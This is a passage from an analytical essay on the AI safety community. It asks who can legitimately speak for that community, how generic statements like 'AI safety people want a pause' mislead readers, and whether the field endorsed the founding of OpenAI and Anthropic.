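Audiences have duties as well. Salkin argues that an audience may treat someone as speaking for a group only if it has concluded that:

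1. it is reasonable to believe that she knows enough to speak for the group in that setting
2. she is willing to do so
3. she has the group's authorisation, or would have it
4. any presumption against treating her as a representative has been met with a good answer.

Salkin admits that these conditions are hard to meet. After twenty years in the field, Irene might easily meet the first two, but the third depends on what she says. Nearly all AI safety researchers might be happy for her to tell the senators that dangerous models need testing. If she tells them that the field wants a pause, researchers who think a pause would be a mistake would refuse to authorise this if asked. The senators could still invite her as an expert, or ask her to describe the disagreement and then call one of her opponents.

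Representatives should consult the people they speak for, be open with them, welcome their criticism and tolerate their dissent. For example, Irene could post her draft testimony on a forum and tell the senators about any objections. Salkin worked out these duties for representatives of oppressed and marginalised groups, which often have few other ways to be heard. AI safety researchers are mostly well educated, and some can contact lawmakers directly, so they depend less on Irene and her mistakes can harm them less. But the duties are modest enough to apply to anyone whose testimony on behalf of others could shape a law.

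Without the group's authorisation, Irene also can't make concessions for it. If a senator offers more research money in exchange for dropping a testing requirement, she can say that she herself would accept, but she can't accept for the field. A researcher who keeps campaigning for the requirement hasn't broken a promise. If a body with authority over its members had sent her to negotiate, she could sometimes fairly criticise members who ignored the deal.

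### "Broad agreement across the field"

Anthropic wrote in its post about the July letter that it was glad to see "broad agreement across the field". According to *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, representing can mean acting for others or portraying something in a particular way. Anthropic did the second by portraying the field as broadly in agreement. It didn't offer to negotiate for other companies or researchers, so it didn't need their authorisation, but its portrayal still has to be accurate.

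The post doesn't specify what the agreement is about. In its comment to CNN, Anthropic added that the agreement concerned the need for tools to pace AI development, "including the ability to slow it". Elsewhere in CNN's article, Gold shortened this to agreement on the need to potentially slow AI development. The change is small, but someone like Sawyer could accept the first version and hesitate over the second.

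"Broad" is ambiguous too. If it means that the agreement extends across many companies, Anthropic had good evidence, because chief scientists at three of its competitors had signed, and they rarely sign the same request. If it means that a large share of the field agrees, the evidence is weak. Only about 4% of the staff at the three companies Trask counted had signed, and almost half of all the signatures came from Anthropic. A company that is reassured by wide agreement should probably leave its own employees out of the count, which would have left fewer than 600 signatures that evening.

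It is also unclear which field Anthropic meant. If it meant the companies building the most advanced AI, then Meta and Google had not taken a position, and xAI's staff were largely or entirely absent. If readers took it to mean AI safety, the letter is even weaker evidence, since it was a statement by employees of AI companies. Under either reading, the count omits an independent researcher who wanted a complete ban, or one who distrusted any government control over AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* lists such unvoiced opinions, which are left out, among the components of representation.

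Anthropic could have avoided this by writing that more than a thousand employees, including senior scientists at several rival companies, wanted governments to develop these tools. That claim is at least as impressive, and anyone could check it.

### Funders and famous researchers

Funders have more power over the AI safety field than anyone who testifies about it. Suppose a programme officer at the field's largest foundation tells a minister that AI safety researchers support licensing. She may know more of them than anyone else, so she could easily meet Salkin's first condition. But the foundation has authority only over its own money and policies, and researchers who accept its grants agree to do certain work without authorising it to speak for them.

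They may also be reluctant to contradict it. In small groups, people sometimes gain the authority to speak for the others because nobody objects. If the residents of a street let the same man talk to the local paper for years, and all of them read it, he may become their spokesman without a vote. But their silence gives him that authority only if they know what he says and can easily object. A researcher whose salary depends on the foundation might stay quiet about the licensing claim even if she thought it false, so the minister should not count her silence as support.

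Ludwig describes a kind of representative who doesn't need the consent of the person she represents. A court can appoint a guardian to manage a child's property, and the guardian then acts in the child's name. Ludwig denies that she is the child's proxy, because the child never authorised her. Her role comes from a legal system in which other people accept it. The AI safety field has no court-appointed guardian, and its members would be unlikely to accept one.

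Fame doesn't give someone the authority to speak for others either, though audiences understandably treat it as if it does. A senator who asks a celebrated scientist how dangerous AI is should listen carefully to the answer, since the scientist may well know. But the scientist's prizes are little help if the senator then asks what other researchers want, because to answer that he needs to have asked them.

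A person can speak for people who disagree with her when a procedure determines who speaks for the group. A member of parliament represents constituents who voted for her opponent, because an election gave her the seat and the next one can take it away. Miguel Garcia-Godinez's *Proxy Responsibility* (2026) mentions a jury that delivers its verdict through a foreperson. Where the law allows majority verdicts, the foreperson may have to announce one that he voted against.

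No such procedure authorises a famous researcher to speak for her field, but she can still describe her opponents' views fairly. If Irene opposes a pause, she can tell the senators that many of her colleagues want one and explain why. Those colleagues would have good reason to complain if she said that the field agreed with her.

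## Why a few members are taken for the whole group

People can mistake a few researchers' opinion for the field's even when nobody claims to speak for it. A reporter who has interviewed five researchers in favour of a pause can write "AI safety people want a pause", and readers can't tell from that sentence whether the five were typical. Linguists call this kind of statement, which generalises without giving a quantity, a generic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* points out that a generic can't answer a question about number. For example, "ravens are black" doesn't answer the question of how many ravens are black, as "most ravens" would.

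The missing quantity also makes a generic hard to refute. In an example from *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language*, a single boy who doesn't play with trucks disproves "all boys play with trucks" but not "boys play with trucks". Similarly, if a reporter writes that "safety researchers support a pause" and someone finds three who oppose it, the reporter can reply that of course there are exceptions. He could say the same about thirty or three hundred, because he never said how many people he meant.

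### Ducks, ticks and paperbacks

The share of a group that has some feature doesn't determine whether people will accept a generic statement about the group. "Ducks lay eggs" sounds true and "ducks are female" sounds false, although there are more female ducks than egg-laying ones. In a more extreme pair from the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie, "ticks carry Lyme disease" seems correct, though only about 1% of ticks carry it, while "books are paperbacks" seems wrong, though more than 80% of books are.

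Leslie argues that people judge a generic by what the feature is as well as by how common it is. They readily accept a generic about a characteristic feature, such as how an animal reproduces, raises its young or looks. They also accept one about a striking feature, especially a dangerous one, even when very few members have it. *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable*, a 2026 study, describes the reasoning behind this second idea. People lose very little by avoiding every tick, but they may fall ill if they wait for proof that most ticks are infected.

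Leslie's account would explain why one violent campaigner can give a whole movement a reputation for violence, while one who plays the harp doesn't give it a reputation for music. But people don't always accept striking generics. According to *Generalizing About Striking Properties*, people in one experiment accepted statements like "sharks attack people" 77% of the time, compared with 96% for statements like "tigers have stripes".

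*Generics and Alternatives* offers a rival explanation, in which what matters is how much more common the feature is in the group than in the groups one might compare it with:

assertability of "Gs are f" = P(f | G) − P(f | alternatives to G)

Suppose that 40% of AI safety researchers want a pause, compared with 10% of other AI researchers. Someone comparing the two groups might naturally say that "AI safety people want a pause", even though only a minority of them do. But 67% of American adults favoured a pause in Verasight's 2025 survey, and someone comparing the same safety researchers with the public might instead say that AI safety people are surprisingly unenthusiastic about pausing. Two writers could therefore disagree about the first claim because one is comparing safety researchers with their colleagues in AI and the other with the public.

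### What people accept and what they infer

Readers conclude more from a generic statement than writers need to accept it, and this gap may do more damage than the vagueness. *Generic statements require little evidence for acceptance but have powerful implications* (Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman, 2010) measured both sides with invented animals on a remote island. Some participants read sentences like "Lorches have purple feathers" and estimated what percentage of lorches had them. Others read that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of lorches had purple feathers and judged whether that sentence was true.

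The first group's estimates averaged about 95%. The second group called the sentence true at much lower percentages, averaging about 70% in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) and roughly 65% in *Children's Developing Intuitions About the Truth Conditions and Implications of Novel Generics* (Brandone, Gelman and Hedglen, 2015).

This second average includes every level at which a participant answered "true", so it can be higher than the minimum they demanded. A participant who answered "true" at every level would have scored 50%, the average of the five levels, and one who answered "true" only at 70% and 90% would have scored 80%. If everyone who accepted a sentence at one level also accepted it at the higher ones, an overall average of 70% means that at least a third of the participants accepted it when half of the animals or fewer had the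 feature.

The scoring does not create the gap by itself, either. For the sentence "Most lorches have purple feathers", both averages were roughly 80%, so participants who heard "most" inferred about the same percentage that other participants required.

Cella and colleagues repeated the experiment with 665 American adults in four studies, and extended it to invented groups of people. They found the same gap, and it was about as large for people as for animals. This is a little surprising, because in a separate check participants expected members of a human group to differ from one another more than animals of one kind do. Hearing a generic seems to have overridden that expectation. In one study, when only 10% of the group had the feature, participants were 17 percentage points more likely to accept a generic about people than one about animals.

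Suppose 30 of the 100 researchers at a workshop want a pause in AI development. A reporter who was there may write, and believe, that AI safety people want a pause. His readers may conclude that nearly everyone in the field does, because that is how people usually understand such a sentence.

He may even have improved their knowledge. Cella and colleagues describe a model by Tessler and Goodman in which speakers use a generic if it would bring the listener's estimate closer to the truth than saying nothing. If 40% of the field really wanted a pause, the sentence would help readers who had guessed 5% before reading it and guessed 60% afterward. They would go from 35 points too low to 20 points too high. But it would mislead readers who already had a good idea of the real share.

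These experiments tested features such as having large tonsils or sleeping under trees, not policy views, and the participants knew only what the sentence told them about the groups. Newspaper readers usually know something about AI safety already, and may discount what they read. The gap is also smaller for features that sound temporary, such as having muddy feathers. An opinion about a pause might sound more temporary than a habit, so the effect could be weaker for policy views.

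The results for dangerous features are less favourable to Leslie. Cella and colleagues found that danger made no difference to whether people accepted a generic, and that people who heard one inferred that a smaller share of the group had the feature when it was dangerous than when it was neutral. In *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024) did find that danger affects acceptance, but thought that earlier work might have overestimated the effect. Cella and colleagues suspect that a feature has to be distinctive as well as dangerous to have an effect. So readers who hear that "doomers incite violence" probably don't conclude that 95% of them do. The accusation can still hurt people who had nothing to do with violence, since few employers or politicians would want to associate with a group if they thought even a tenth of its members were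 violent.

### Judging a group by one member

People sometimes generalise from one member of a group even after learning that the member is unusual. In 1980 Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett gave participants a detailed account of one woman on welfare. They told some participants that she had been on it for a typical length of time and others that she had been on it much longer than normal. According to Changing Minds' *Biased sampling*, a control group received no information about how typical she was. The story left participants with a poor opinion of welfare recipients in general, and what they were told about her time on welfare made little or no difference. Psychologists count this as one form of the group attribution error.

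Generalising from one case can be reasonable. A traveller who sees one local bus arrive on time has learned something about the buses. The mistake in the experiment was that people with good reason to disregard the woman judged the rest of the group by her as readily as people without one.

The man arrested for attacking Sam Altman's home in April 2026 is a similar case. PauseAI pointed out that he had posted few messages on its server, to show that he was not typical. If readers behaved like Hamill's participants, the message count did little to offset the story of a young man with a Molotov cocktail.

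The other form of the error is inferring members' opinions from a group's decision. In 1985 Scott Allison and David Messick described public policy decisions to participants and varied how each was made. In one version a single leader decided without a vote. In others the public voted, with a turnout of either more than 90% or only about half. A leader's decision alone is no evidence of what the citizens want, so participants should have inferred much less from it than from a vote with very high turnout. But in all the versions they inferred that the citizens' opinions matched the decision.

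The institute that votes on premises ends up supporting a pause that two-thirds of its staff oppose. An outsider who read its announcement would probably make the same mistake and assume that its researchers wanted one. A journalist could then quote a researcher who opposes the pause as a rebel, although she belongs to the majority.

Follow-up studies found that people make this second mistake more often about groups they see as unlike their own, uniform or hostile, and that it tends to disappear when they judge their own group. They know that a deadline or an odd voting rule affected their own side's decision, but they explain the other side's decision by what its members want. Allison took part in most of these studies, so more work from other laboratories would be useful. Corneille and colleagues, a separate team, reported in 2001 that people see threatening groups as more extreme and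 their members as more alike.

### Outsiders look more alike

People also tend to think that members of other groups are more alike than members of their own. In 1980 George Quattrone and Edward Jones showed students at Princeton and Rutgers universities a film of a student making a simple choice. They told participants that he attended one of the two universities, and asked what share of students there would choose the same. Participants generalised more from his choice when told he attended the university that wasn't their own.

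An AI company engineer who has argued with colleagues about safety for years knows how much they differ, but he may know campaigners only from a few posts that annoyed him. Likewise, a campaigner may be able to tell apart six views of a pause among her friends but think that the engineers all want to be the first to build superintelligence.

Guinote et al. (2002) call the effect consistent but not universal. In four studies of young people's views of their own and each other's ethnic groups, Judd, Park and colleagues (1995) failed to find it among White American students, though the African American participants' judgments did fit earlier findings. The effect sometimes reverses among people who identify strongly with their own group, who then see it as the more uniform one, particularly on the points that define it. A longstanding member who writes that "we all know a pause is needed" may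 be overestimating how much her own friends agree.

Some of the perceived sameness may also be real. Guinote et al. had more and less powerful groups interact, and their results suggest that members of the powerful groups actually behaved more differently from one another. *They’re All the Same!. . . but for Several Different Reasons*, a review of this research, lists a group's real variability as one influence on how varied it looks. People who entered AI safety through the same forum and fellowship may well be more alike than outsiders of the same age. It is difficult to find out on which points they are alike without assuming that they agree about everything else.

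### Rewriting a generic as a checkable claim

A writer can reduce these errors by saying how many people did something, which group they belong to, and when. The commentator who told "the doomers" in April 2026 to consider what they had "helped incite" might have written: "In April 2026 police arrested one man for attacking Sam Altman's home. He had written about human extinction from AI and had posted 34 messages on a campaign group's public server." Anyone can check this, and it accuses nobody else. The commentator would object that it omits his point about how alarming language from many people affects others. He may be right about that effect, but to show it he would have to name the writers and the posts, and show that the man had read them.

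Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* claims that the community tried to get AI regulated through a few well-connected experts. This is harder to rewrite. With the total from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, one version would be: "In 2025, *x* of 49 AI safety organisations doing non-technical work sought regulation mainly through private meetings with officials." No published count gives *x*, which is useful to know before blaming the community for the strategy. Counting organisations might also mislead. If three of them had nearly all the meetings that mattered, "three of 49" would make a dominant strategy look marginal, and it would be better to count meetings.

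People inside AI safety generalise about the companies too. Tegmark wrote that members of his Camp A, who include company heads, typically argue that their own side had better build superintelligence first. The word "typically" makes this hardly easier to check than an unqualified generalisation. A firmer version is "In October 2025 none of the chief executives of the leading US AI companies signed the statement against superintelligence, although Tegmark had invited them all." This omits the motive, which was the most interesting part of his claim but which he could not observe. It also leaves out the companies' employees, who may disagree with the chief executives. Nine months later, Dario Amodei signed a letter asking for the means to slow AI development. The dated sentence is still true, but a reader of Tegmark's undated claim might not have expected Amodei to sign.

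All three versions are longer than the originals, but some evidence suggests they won't sound weak. In *Generics in science communication*, a 2026 study of how laypeople and scientists read research conclusions, participants found past-tense claims more credible than generics, though they thought the generics applied more broadly.

Readers can overlook a quantity even when the sentence states it. In *Do ducks lay eggs*, a study that Leslie co-wrote, people judged statements such as "all ducks lay eggs". They often called these true, though less often than the plain generics, and they presumably knew that male ducks don't lay eggs. Someone who reads "four in ten AI safety researchers want a pause" may likewise remember only that AI safety researchers want one. Including the opponents in the sentence is safer, as in "four in ten want a pause and five in ten don't".

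### When generics are harmless

Generics are hard to avoid, even for people whose job requires precision. Psychologists writing in TheScienceBreaker report that 79% of the 1,149 articles they examined from leading psychology journals contained at least one generic about the results. A newspaper that gave a percentage for every group would be tedious to read, and a writer who has no figures shouldn't invent precision by replacing "AI safety people" with "most AI safety people". "Some" or "several I spoke to" would be more honest.

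A generic can also be more informative than a number. "AI safety researchers test new models for dangerous abilities" is a good description of the field, even if only a tenth of them do such tests. Testing is an established part of the field's work, much as laying eggs is part of how ducks live, and organisations such as METR are devoted to it. "A tenth of AI safety researchers test new models" would be accurate, but a newcomer might take the tests for a minor hobby. A newcomer who reads that "AI safety people publish on LessWrong" learns where to look for their arguments, even if many of them never post there.

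Such sentences are harmless as long as nobody needs to know how many members they describe. A caterer who hears that AI safety people eat vegan food may order too much of it for their conference and leave the organisers with leftovers. If a senator hears that AI safety people want a pause and counts on their support for her bill, she may lose the vote.

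## Did the AI safety community endorse the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic?

A reader on the forum LessWrong once remarked that it was "as if AI safety community created OpenAI". In *williamkiely's Shortform*, the thread where the remark appeared, William Kiely explains that he first voted against it, then reconsidered and withdrew his vote. He judged the remark "true enough" and wrote down his reasoning.

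The remark was a reply to a passage from Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In 2015 DeepMind arranged a secret meeting of philosophers and technologists about a board to oversee Google's AI. Hassabis let Elon Musk convene it at Musk's headquarters in California, partly to keep potential rivals on his side. Musk listened to the presentations and then founded OpenAI with Sam Altman, which was the opposite of what DeepMind's founders wanted. Another reader thought "as if" was too weak, because Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a conference in Puerto Rico had led directly to OpenAI's founding.

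Kiely's argument runs roughly like this:

1. The community's ideas persuaded Musk that AI would matter enormously, which helped lead him to co-found OpenAI.
2. Musk belonged to the community.
3. Other members, such as Max Tegmark, approved of OpenAI's creation.
4. So the community in effect created OpenAI.

He grants that the community's members don't all agree, and that influencing a founder is different from founding a company. So to argue that the community created OpenAI, rather than only influencing Musk, he has to show that Musk was a member and that other members approved of the founding.

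### From Musk to the community

There is good evidence that people in AI safety influenced the founding of OpenAI. A comment under *OpenAI Email Archives* notes that Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence* and that each met Bostrom at least once in 2015. Yudkowsky and Soares report in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that Altman once claimed Yudkowsky "was critical in the decision to start OpenAI". They list this among the effects of their institute's work that they now regard with "ambivalence or regret", so they aren't boasting. Keach Hagey (2025) describes a route that didn't involve Musk, in which Yudkowsky influenced the investor Peter Thiel, and Thiel's conversations with Altman about DeepMind's progress contributed to the idea of OpenAI.

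The founders' emails, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, suggest that rivalry with Google mattered as well. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he thought almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Greenspun (2023), in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*, quotes an account in which Musk was unhappy that Google's Larry Page did not share his concern about AI. By February 2016 Musk was writing that DeepMind caused him "extreme mental stress". Fear of AI and fear of Google winning are hard to separate in these messages, and the founders may not have separated them either.

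Kiely relies on a different email, which the co-founder Greg Brockman sent on 31 January 2018, more than two years after the founding. In a list of ways to keep the "moral high ground", Brockman urged more work on safety and said OpenAI was unwilling to destroy the world in a race. Altman's emails from 2015 are better evidence. In June he told Musk that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and in November he proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released anything that might endanger humanity.

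But even strong influence doesn't show approval. Hassabis met one of his DeepMind co-founders at a lecture on AI safety, and they met their first major funder through a conference organised by Yudkowsky's institute. If a community endorsed everything its ideas inspired, this one would have endorsed both DeepMind and OpenAI, which Musk and Altman founded to oppose DeepMind.

Musk gave $10 million to Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, so he belongs to the community if large donors count as members. But Kiely wrote that the remark would be accurate if Musk was part of the community "and was acting on its behalf". By the end of his argument, he has replaced the second condition with approval from some members, which is much easier to satisfy. A member's action doesn't become the community's action just because some other members endorse it. Musk may even have acted against some members' wishes,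 since Tegmark's broad definition of the community also includes Hassabis, one of the people who least wanted OpenAI to exist.

Kiely cites the end of Tegmark's 2017 book, *Life 3.0*, as evidence that Tegmark approved of OpenAI's creation, which Kiely says the book presents as good news. He was paraphrasing from memory and seems to have misplaced one event. He remembers Musk announcing the donation on stage at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2014, while a study guide from SuperSummary places the announcement at the Puerto Rico conference. The same guide lists OpenAI among the organisations whose safety research advanced between 2015 and 2017, which fits Kiely's recollection that Tegmark was pleased. But Kiely goes on to infer that a "significant part" of the community endorsed the founding at the time, although Tegmark is one person, if a well-connected one, and published the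 book two years after the founding.

### How to check a claim of endorsement

Kiely posted his reasoning to find out why people disagreed with it. Much of the disagreement is probably about wording, since he and his critics could agree on every fact about Musk and Tegmark and still disagree about whether "created" is the right word. The following procedure leaves the choice of wording until last.

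1. Fix the population, the verb, the object and the date.
2. Collect what people said and did at the time, and keep later recollections separate.
3. Search for dissent as hard as for approval.
4. Separate approval from help. A person can applaud a company without lifting a finger for it, or sell it computers while wishing it didn't exist.
5. Separate help from necessity, by asking what would have happened without it.
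6. Choose the strongest wording that the evidence supports.

For OpenAI, the community can be defined as everyone who in December 2015 worked on preventing a catastrophe from advanced AI, funded that work or regularly wrote about it. The question is whether these people endorsed the non-profit laboratory that Musk and Altman announced on 11 December, with its plan to spread AI as widely as possible. A strict test would count only views expressed that month. Extending the period to the end of 2017 adds evidence, including Tegmark's book, but anyone who spoke in 2017 was judging a laboratory that already existed.

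The population is the least satisfactory part of this, because nobody had a list of the community's members. Counting OpenAI's founders as members because they founded it would make it true by definition that members founded OpenAI. The same problem arises if OpenAI is considered part of the field from its first day, a view that follows from Timelines Wiki, which treats the founding as one of the signs that AI safety was becoming mainstream in 2015.

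OpenAI's founders weren't mainly addressing the safety community. When Brockman sent Musk a draft of the announcement, he wanted it to appeal to AI researchers, or at least to those he hoped to hire. Musk wanted the general public to root for them. In the opening paragraphs they exchanged three days before the launch, they promised to benefit humanity and to keep AI from being concentrated in a few hands, but didn't mention safety.

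### Early critics of OpenAI

The first detailed objection came within a week, on 17 December 2015, when the blogger Scott Alexander attacked the plan to make OpenAI's work freely available in *Should AI Be Open?* He imagines a careful researcher, Dr. Good, and a careless one, Dr. Amoral. Building AI without testing it is faster, so Dr. Amoral will win a fair race. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good, giving her a long enough lead to test her work. But if she publishes her results as she goes, she loses that lead, because Dr. Amoral can download her plans and switch on his machine while she is still testing hers.

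Alexander accepted that if AI improves slowly and people can easily control it, giving it to everyone keeps any one company from becoming too powerful. But he thought a fast and dangerous transition was more likely, and cited Bostrom and Yudkowsky among those who worry that AI could go from modest to superhuman ability very quickly. This shows that two of the community's most influential thinkers had reason to dislike OpenAI's plan, but not that either of them condemned the launch that month.

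Alexander also did not say that OpenAI should not exist. He knew that several people behind it had read Bostrom and were deeply concerned about AI risk, and he hoped they knew something he didn't. He called the project an act of desperation by people who saw the race speeding up. Someone counting opinions would have to record him as opposed to open publication and very worried about the rest of the project.

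The Future of Life Institute republished his essay on its website. This makes it harder to treat Tegmark's later praise as the view of everyone around him, because his own institute was circulating the main argument against OpenAI's plan. It doesn't make the institute a critic of OpenAI, since republishing an essay doesn't imply agreement with it.

The criticism also reached the founders. On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court papers emailed Musk a link to Alexander's essay and warned that OpenAI's approach might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, partly because it helped with recruiting, and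 Musk answered "Yup".

Three weeks after the launch, two founders privately expected to drop the policy that Alexander had criticised. Both Alexander and the people who welcomed OpenAI for its openness were therefore responding to a policy its founders didn't plan to keep. People endorse an organisation as they understand it, and the public understood OpenAI less well than its founders did.

### The $30 million grant

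The most substantial sign of approval was a March 2017 grant of $30 million over three years from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Its *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains the reasons for the grant at length. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its work on safety and governance.

The grant was an official decision, so it is good evidence of Open Philanthropy's position, which was more qualified than the sum suggests. Open Philanthropy expected the money to be useful in itself, but said the case for the grant depended on the influence that would come with it. It also said that when OpenAI launched, it had disagreed with OpenAI's account of the risks and how to reduce them. It thought distributing AI widely might turn out to be a good strategy or a bad one. By 2017 it knew of no clear remaining disagreements. The field's largest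 funder thus approved of OpenAI as it stood in 2017 but had doubts about Musk and Altman's founding plan.

A funder may also give money to influence a project it wishes nobody had started, just as residents who fought a new road may later raise money for a pedestrian crossing. Open Philanthropy viewed OpenAI more favorably than those residents viewed the road, and considered OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned", but the grant alone couldn't have shown this.

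The size of the grant is also a poor measure of approval. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records $3.75 million over three years for Yudkowsky's institute, an eighth of what OpenAI received. Open Philanthropy explained that if powerful AI came within about twenty years, OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important, far more so than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It added that it was willing to spend a lot on a small chance of a very large effect, which a funder can do while still expecting the grant to achieve little.

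Others noticed that people would take the grant as approval anyway. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if the money wasn't important to OpenAI, it must have been getting "buy-in" as an AI safety venture instead. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He wrote a month after the announcement, so his criticism could not have been influenced by OpenAI's later history.

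Personal ties are another reason not to treat the grant as the field's judgment. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The disclosure was honest, and these people may have known OpenAI better than anyone outside it, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of strangers.

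### The non-profit and the company it became

OpenAI was a non-profit when Tegmark and Open Philanthropy judged it. Musk's draft of the launch statement described it as free of any "obligation to generate financial returns". According to OpenAI's timeline, its researchers realised early in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing power. Two years later Altman sent Musk the draft announcement of a new company in which investors could earn a limited return, set at a hundred times their investment for the first investors. The non-profit's board kept control, and any profit above the limit belonged to the non-profit.

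Praising the laboratory in 2017 didn't mean approving of this structure or of anything OpenAI has done since. Someone who thinks the restructuring betrayed the founding mission may have been delighted by the founding. Tegmark seems to have made a similar shift, since by 2025 he was placing Altman in the camp that Tegmark opposes. A critic can fairly say that Tegmark misjudged OpenAI in 2017, but not that he endorsed a race to superintelligence.

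Approval of an organization can extend to its later changes if the supporter renews that approval or could clearly foresee the changes. Open Philanthropy planned to review its OpenAI grant every year, with a fuller review after three years to assess whether OpenAI was a significant positive force. If it had renewed the grant after OpenAI restructured, its position would have been much clearer.

### Whether a rival would have appeared anyway

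According to a follow-up in Kiely's thread, OpenAI or something like it would have been founded anyway. AI was always going to be a big deal, and competition would eventually have produced several firms trying to build it, with founders who claimed noble motives. Billionaires like Musk might have needed a different pitch. On this view, the community helped create OpenAI, but its help wasn't necessary.

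Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) gives reasons to doubt this. Hao found that even in Silicon Valley, other companies and investors did not invest heavily in ever-larger language models until OpenAI had released ChatGPT. She attributes OpenAI's course to an unusual combination of billionaire backing, ideology and Altman's talent for raising money. Another laboratory might well have appeared by 2018 or 2020 and still have taken years longer to build anything like ChatGPT. For people who think the world needs time to prepare for advanced AI, those years are most of what matters, so "it would have happened eventually" is only a partial defence.

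People have had a similar argument over Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant. The grant came fifteen months after OpenAI was founded, so it can't have been necessary for the founding. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) gives OpenAI's own figures for its non-profit fundraising, which are under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from everyone else combined. If the second figure includes the grant, Open Philanthropy supplied roughly a fifth of the non-profit's funding. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, a commenter who had reread the correspondence from 2016 put the chance that OpenAI wouldn't have started up without the grant at "effectively 0%". Without it, OpenAI would probably have had to raise money and create its for-profit arm sooner.

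Another commenter replied that OpenAI might have run out of money before achieving anything impressive enough to attract Microsoft. He compared its research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1% chance of a breakthrough. The chance of at least one breakthrough in *n* draws is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 65% with $105 million and 74% with another $30 million. If OpenAI could have called on a billion dollars, as its founders had announced, the chance would have been above 99.9% with or without the grant. The first commenter thought the urn was a bad analogy, since in his experience investors respond to a good story and smaller milestones. He may be right, but even if the analogy holds, the grant mattered only to the extent that OpenAI's other funding was limited.

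All of this concerns how much the community's ideas and money changed events, which is a separate question from who approved. A voter who backs a candidate in a landslide has endorsed her, although she would have won without that vote, so someone accused of endorsing OpenAI can't answer that it would have existed anyway. Bostrom's book might have been essential to OpenAI's creation even if he had hated the whole idea, so disapproving of OpenAI is no answer to the charge of having caused it.

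### Anthropic and "broad support"

In 2021 a group of researchers who had left OpenAI announced Anthropic. Hao writes that the company embraced a reputation as the principled one that put AI safety first. In a long critical essay posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025, one writer claims that the safety community responded with "broad support". He says that prominent people recommended that engineers apply and that allied billionaires invested. He warned that the essay was not a balanced analysis. He wanted to show that supporting Anthropic had been a mistake, and the mistake would seem bigger if nearly everyone had made it.

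Anthropic differs from OpenAI in its founders' ties to the AI safety community. Musk was a donor, while Dario Amodei had worked on AI safety for years and advised the field's largest funder. Members of the AI safety community founded Anthropic on almost any test of membership, except a narrow one that excludes company staff. That doesn't show they acted on anyone else's behalf, and the company has not encouraged that idea. The forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* complains that the company has distanced itself from effective altruism, when it could have said that many of its staff are motivated by the movement's principles.

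Anthropic's first investors are the best evidence of support for its founding. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has long funded AI safety, both invested in the first round. An early version of the essay also counted Sam Bankman-Fried. Tallinn corrected this, noting that Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX bought $500 million of non-voting shares later, when the company was well under way, so the purchase may show approval of Anthropic in 2022 but not of its founding.

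Tallinn also answered the charge that someone who fears AI shouldn't invest in it. Well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, he wrote, and without him Anthropic would probably have been funded just as well by ordinary venture capitalists. His policy is to invest in AI companies and spend the proceeds on AI safety, so he has more to donate when AI advances quickly and donations are most needed. He conceded that being able to point to like-minded investors may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff.

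This is a serious defence against the accusation that his money sped up AI. It is a much weaker defence against the charge that he endorsed Anthropic, for the same reason as before, and Tallinn seems to know it. He wrote that the signal of approval had given him pause, and that he had spoken to Yudkowsky and Soares about the investment around that time. He still doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined. The phrase "allied billionaires invested" leaves out that he had reservations and helped anyway.

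Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in the field's online debates, had the chance to invest in Anthropic and turned it down. He explained in 2025 that he had not wanted to signal approval of the company's plans, take part in something he thought increased the danger, or become biased in the company's favour. He gave this explanation after the fact, not when he refused. Most people with doubts were never offered shares, so it is unknown how many others would have refused.

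It is also unclear what the supporters were endorsing. According to one forum commenter, Moskovitz believed that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. When the commenter raised this with several employees, some said it had never been an explicit commitment. If the account is accurate, one of the two main safety-minded investors thought the company he backed was more cautious than some of its employees did.

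Open criticism from inside the field is easy to find from 2023 onwards. Oliver Habryka, explaining why he was closing a shared office for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, said he feared that supporters of Anthropic were "adding another player to an AI arms race". Five of the experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* thought the existence of the leading companies was probably bad. These opinions show that support wasn't general by the time they were expressed. However, they date from two years or more after Anthropic's founding, and some of these critics may have been hopeful in 2021. The claim of "broad support" in 2021 could still be true, but nobody seems to have asked enough people at the time, and two investors and some career advice aren't enough to establish it.

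### Silence and taking a job

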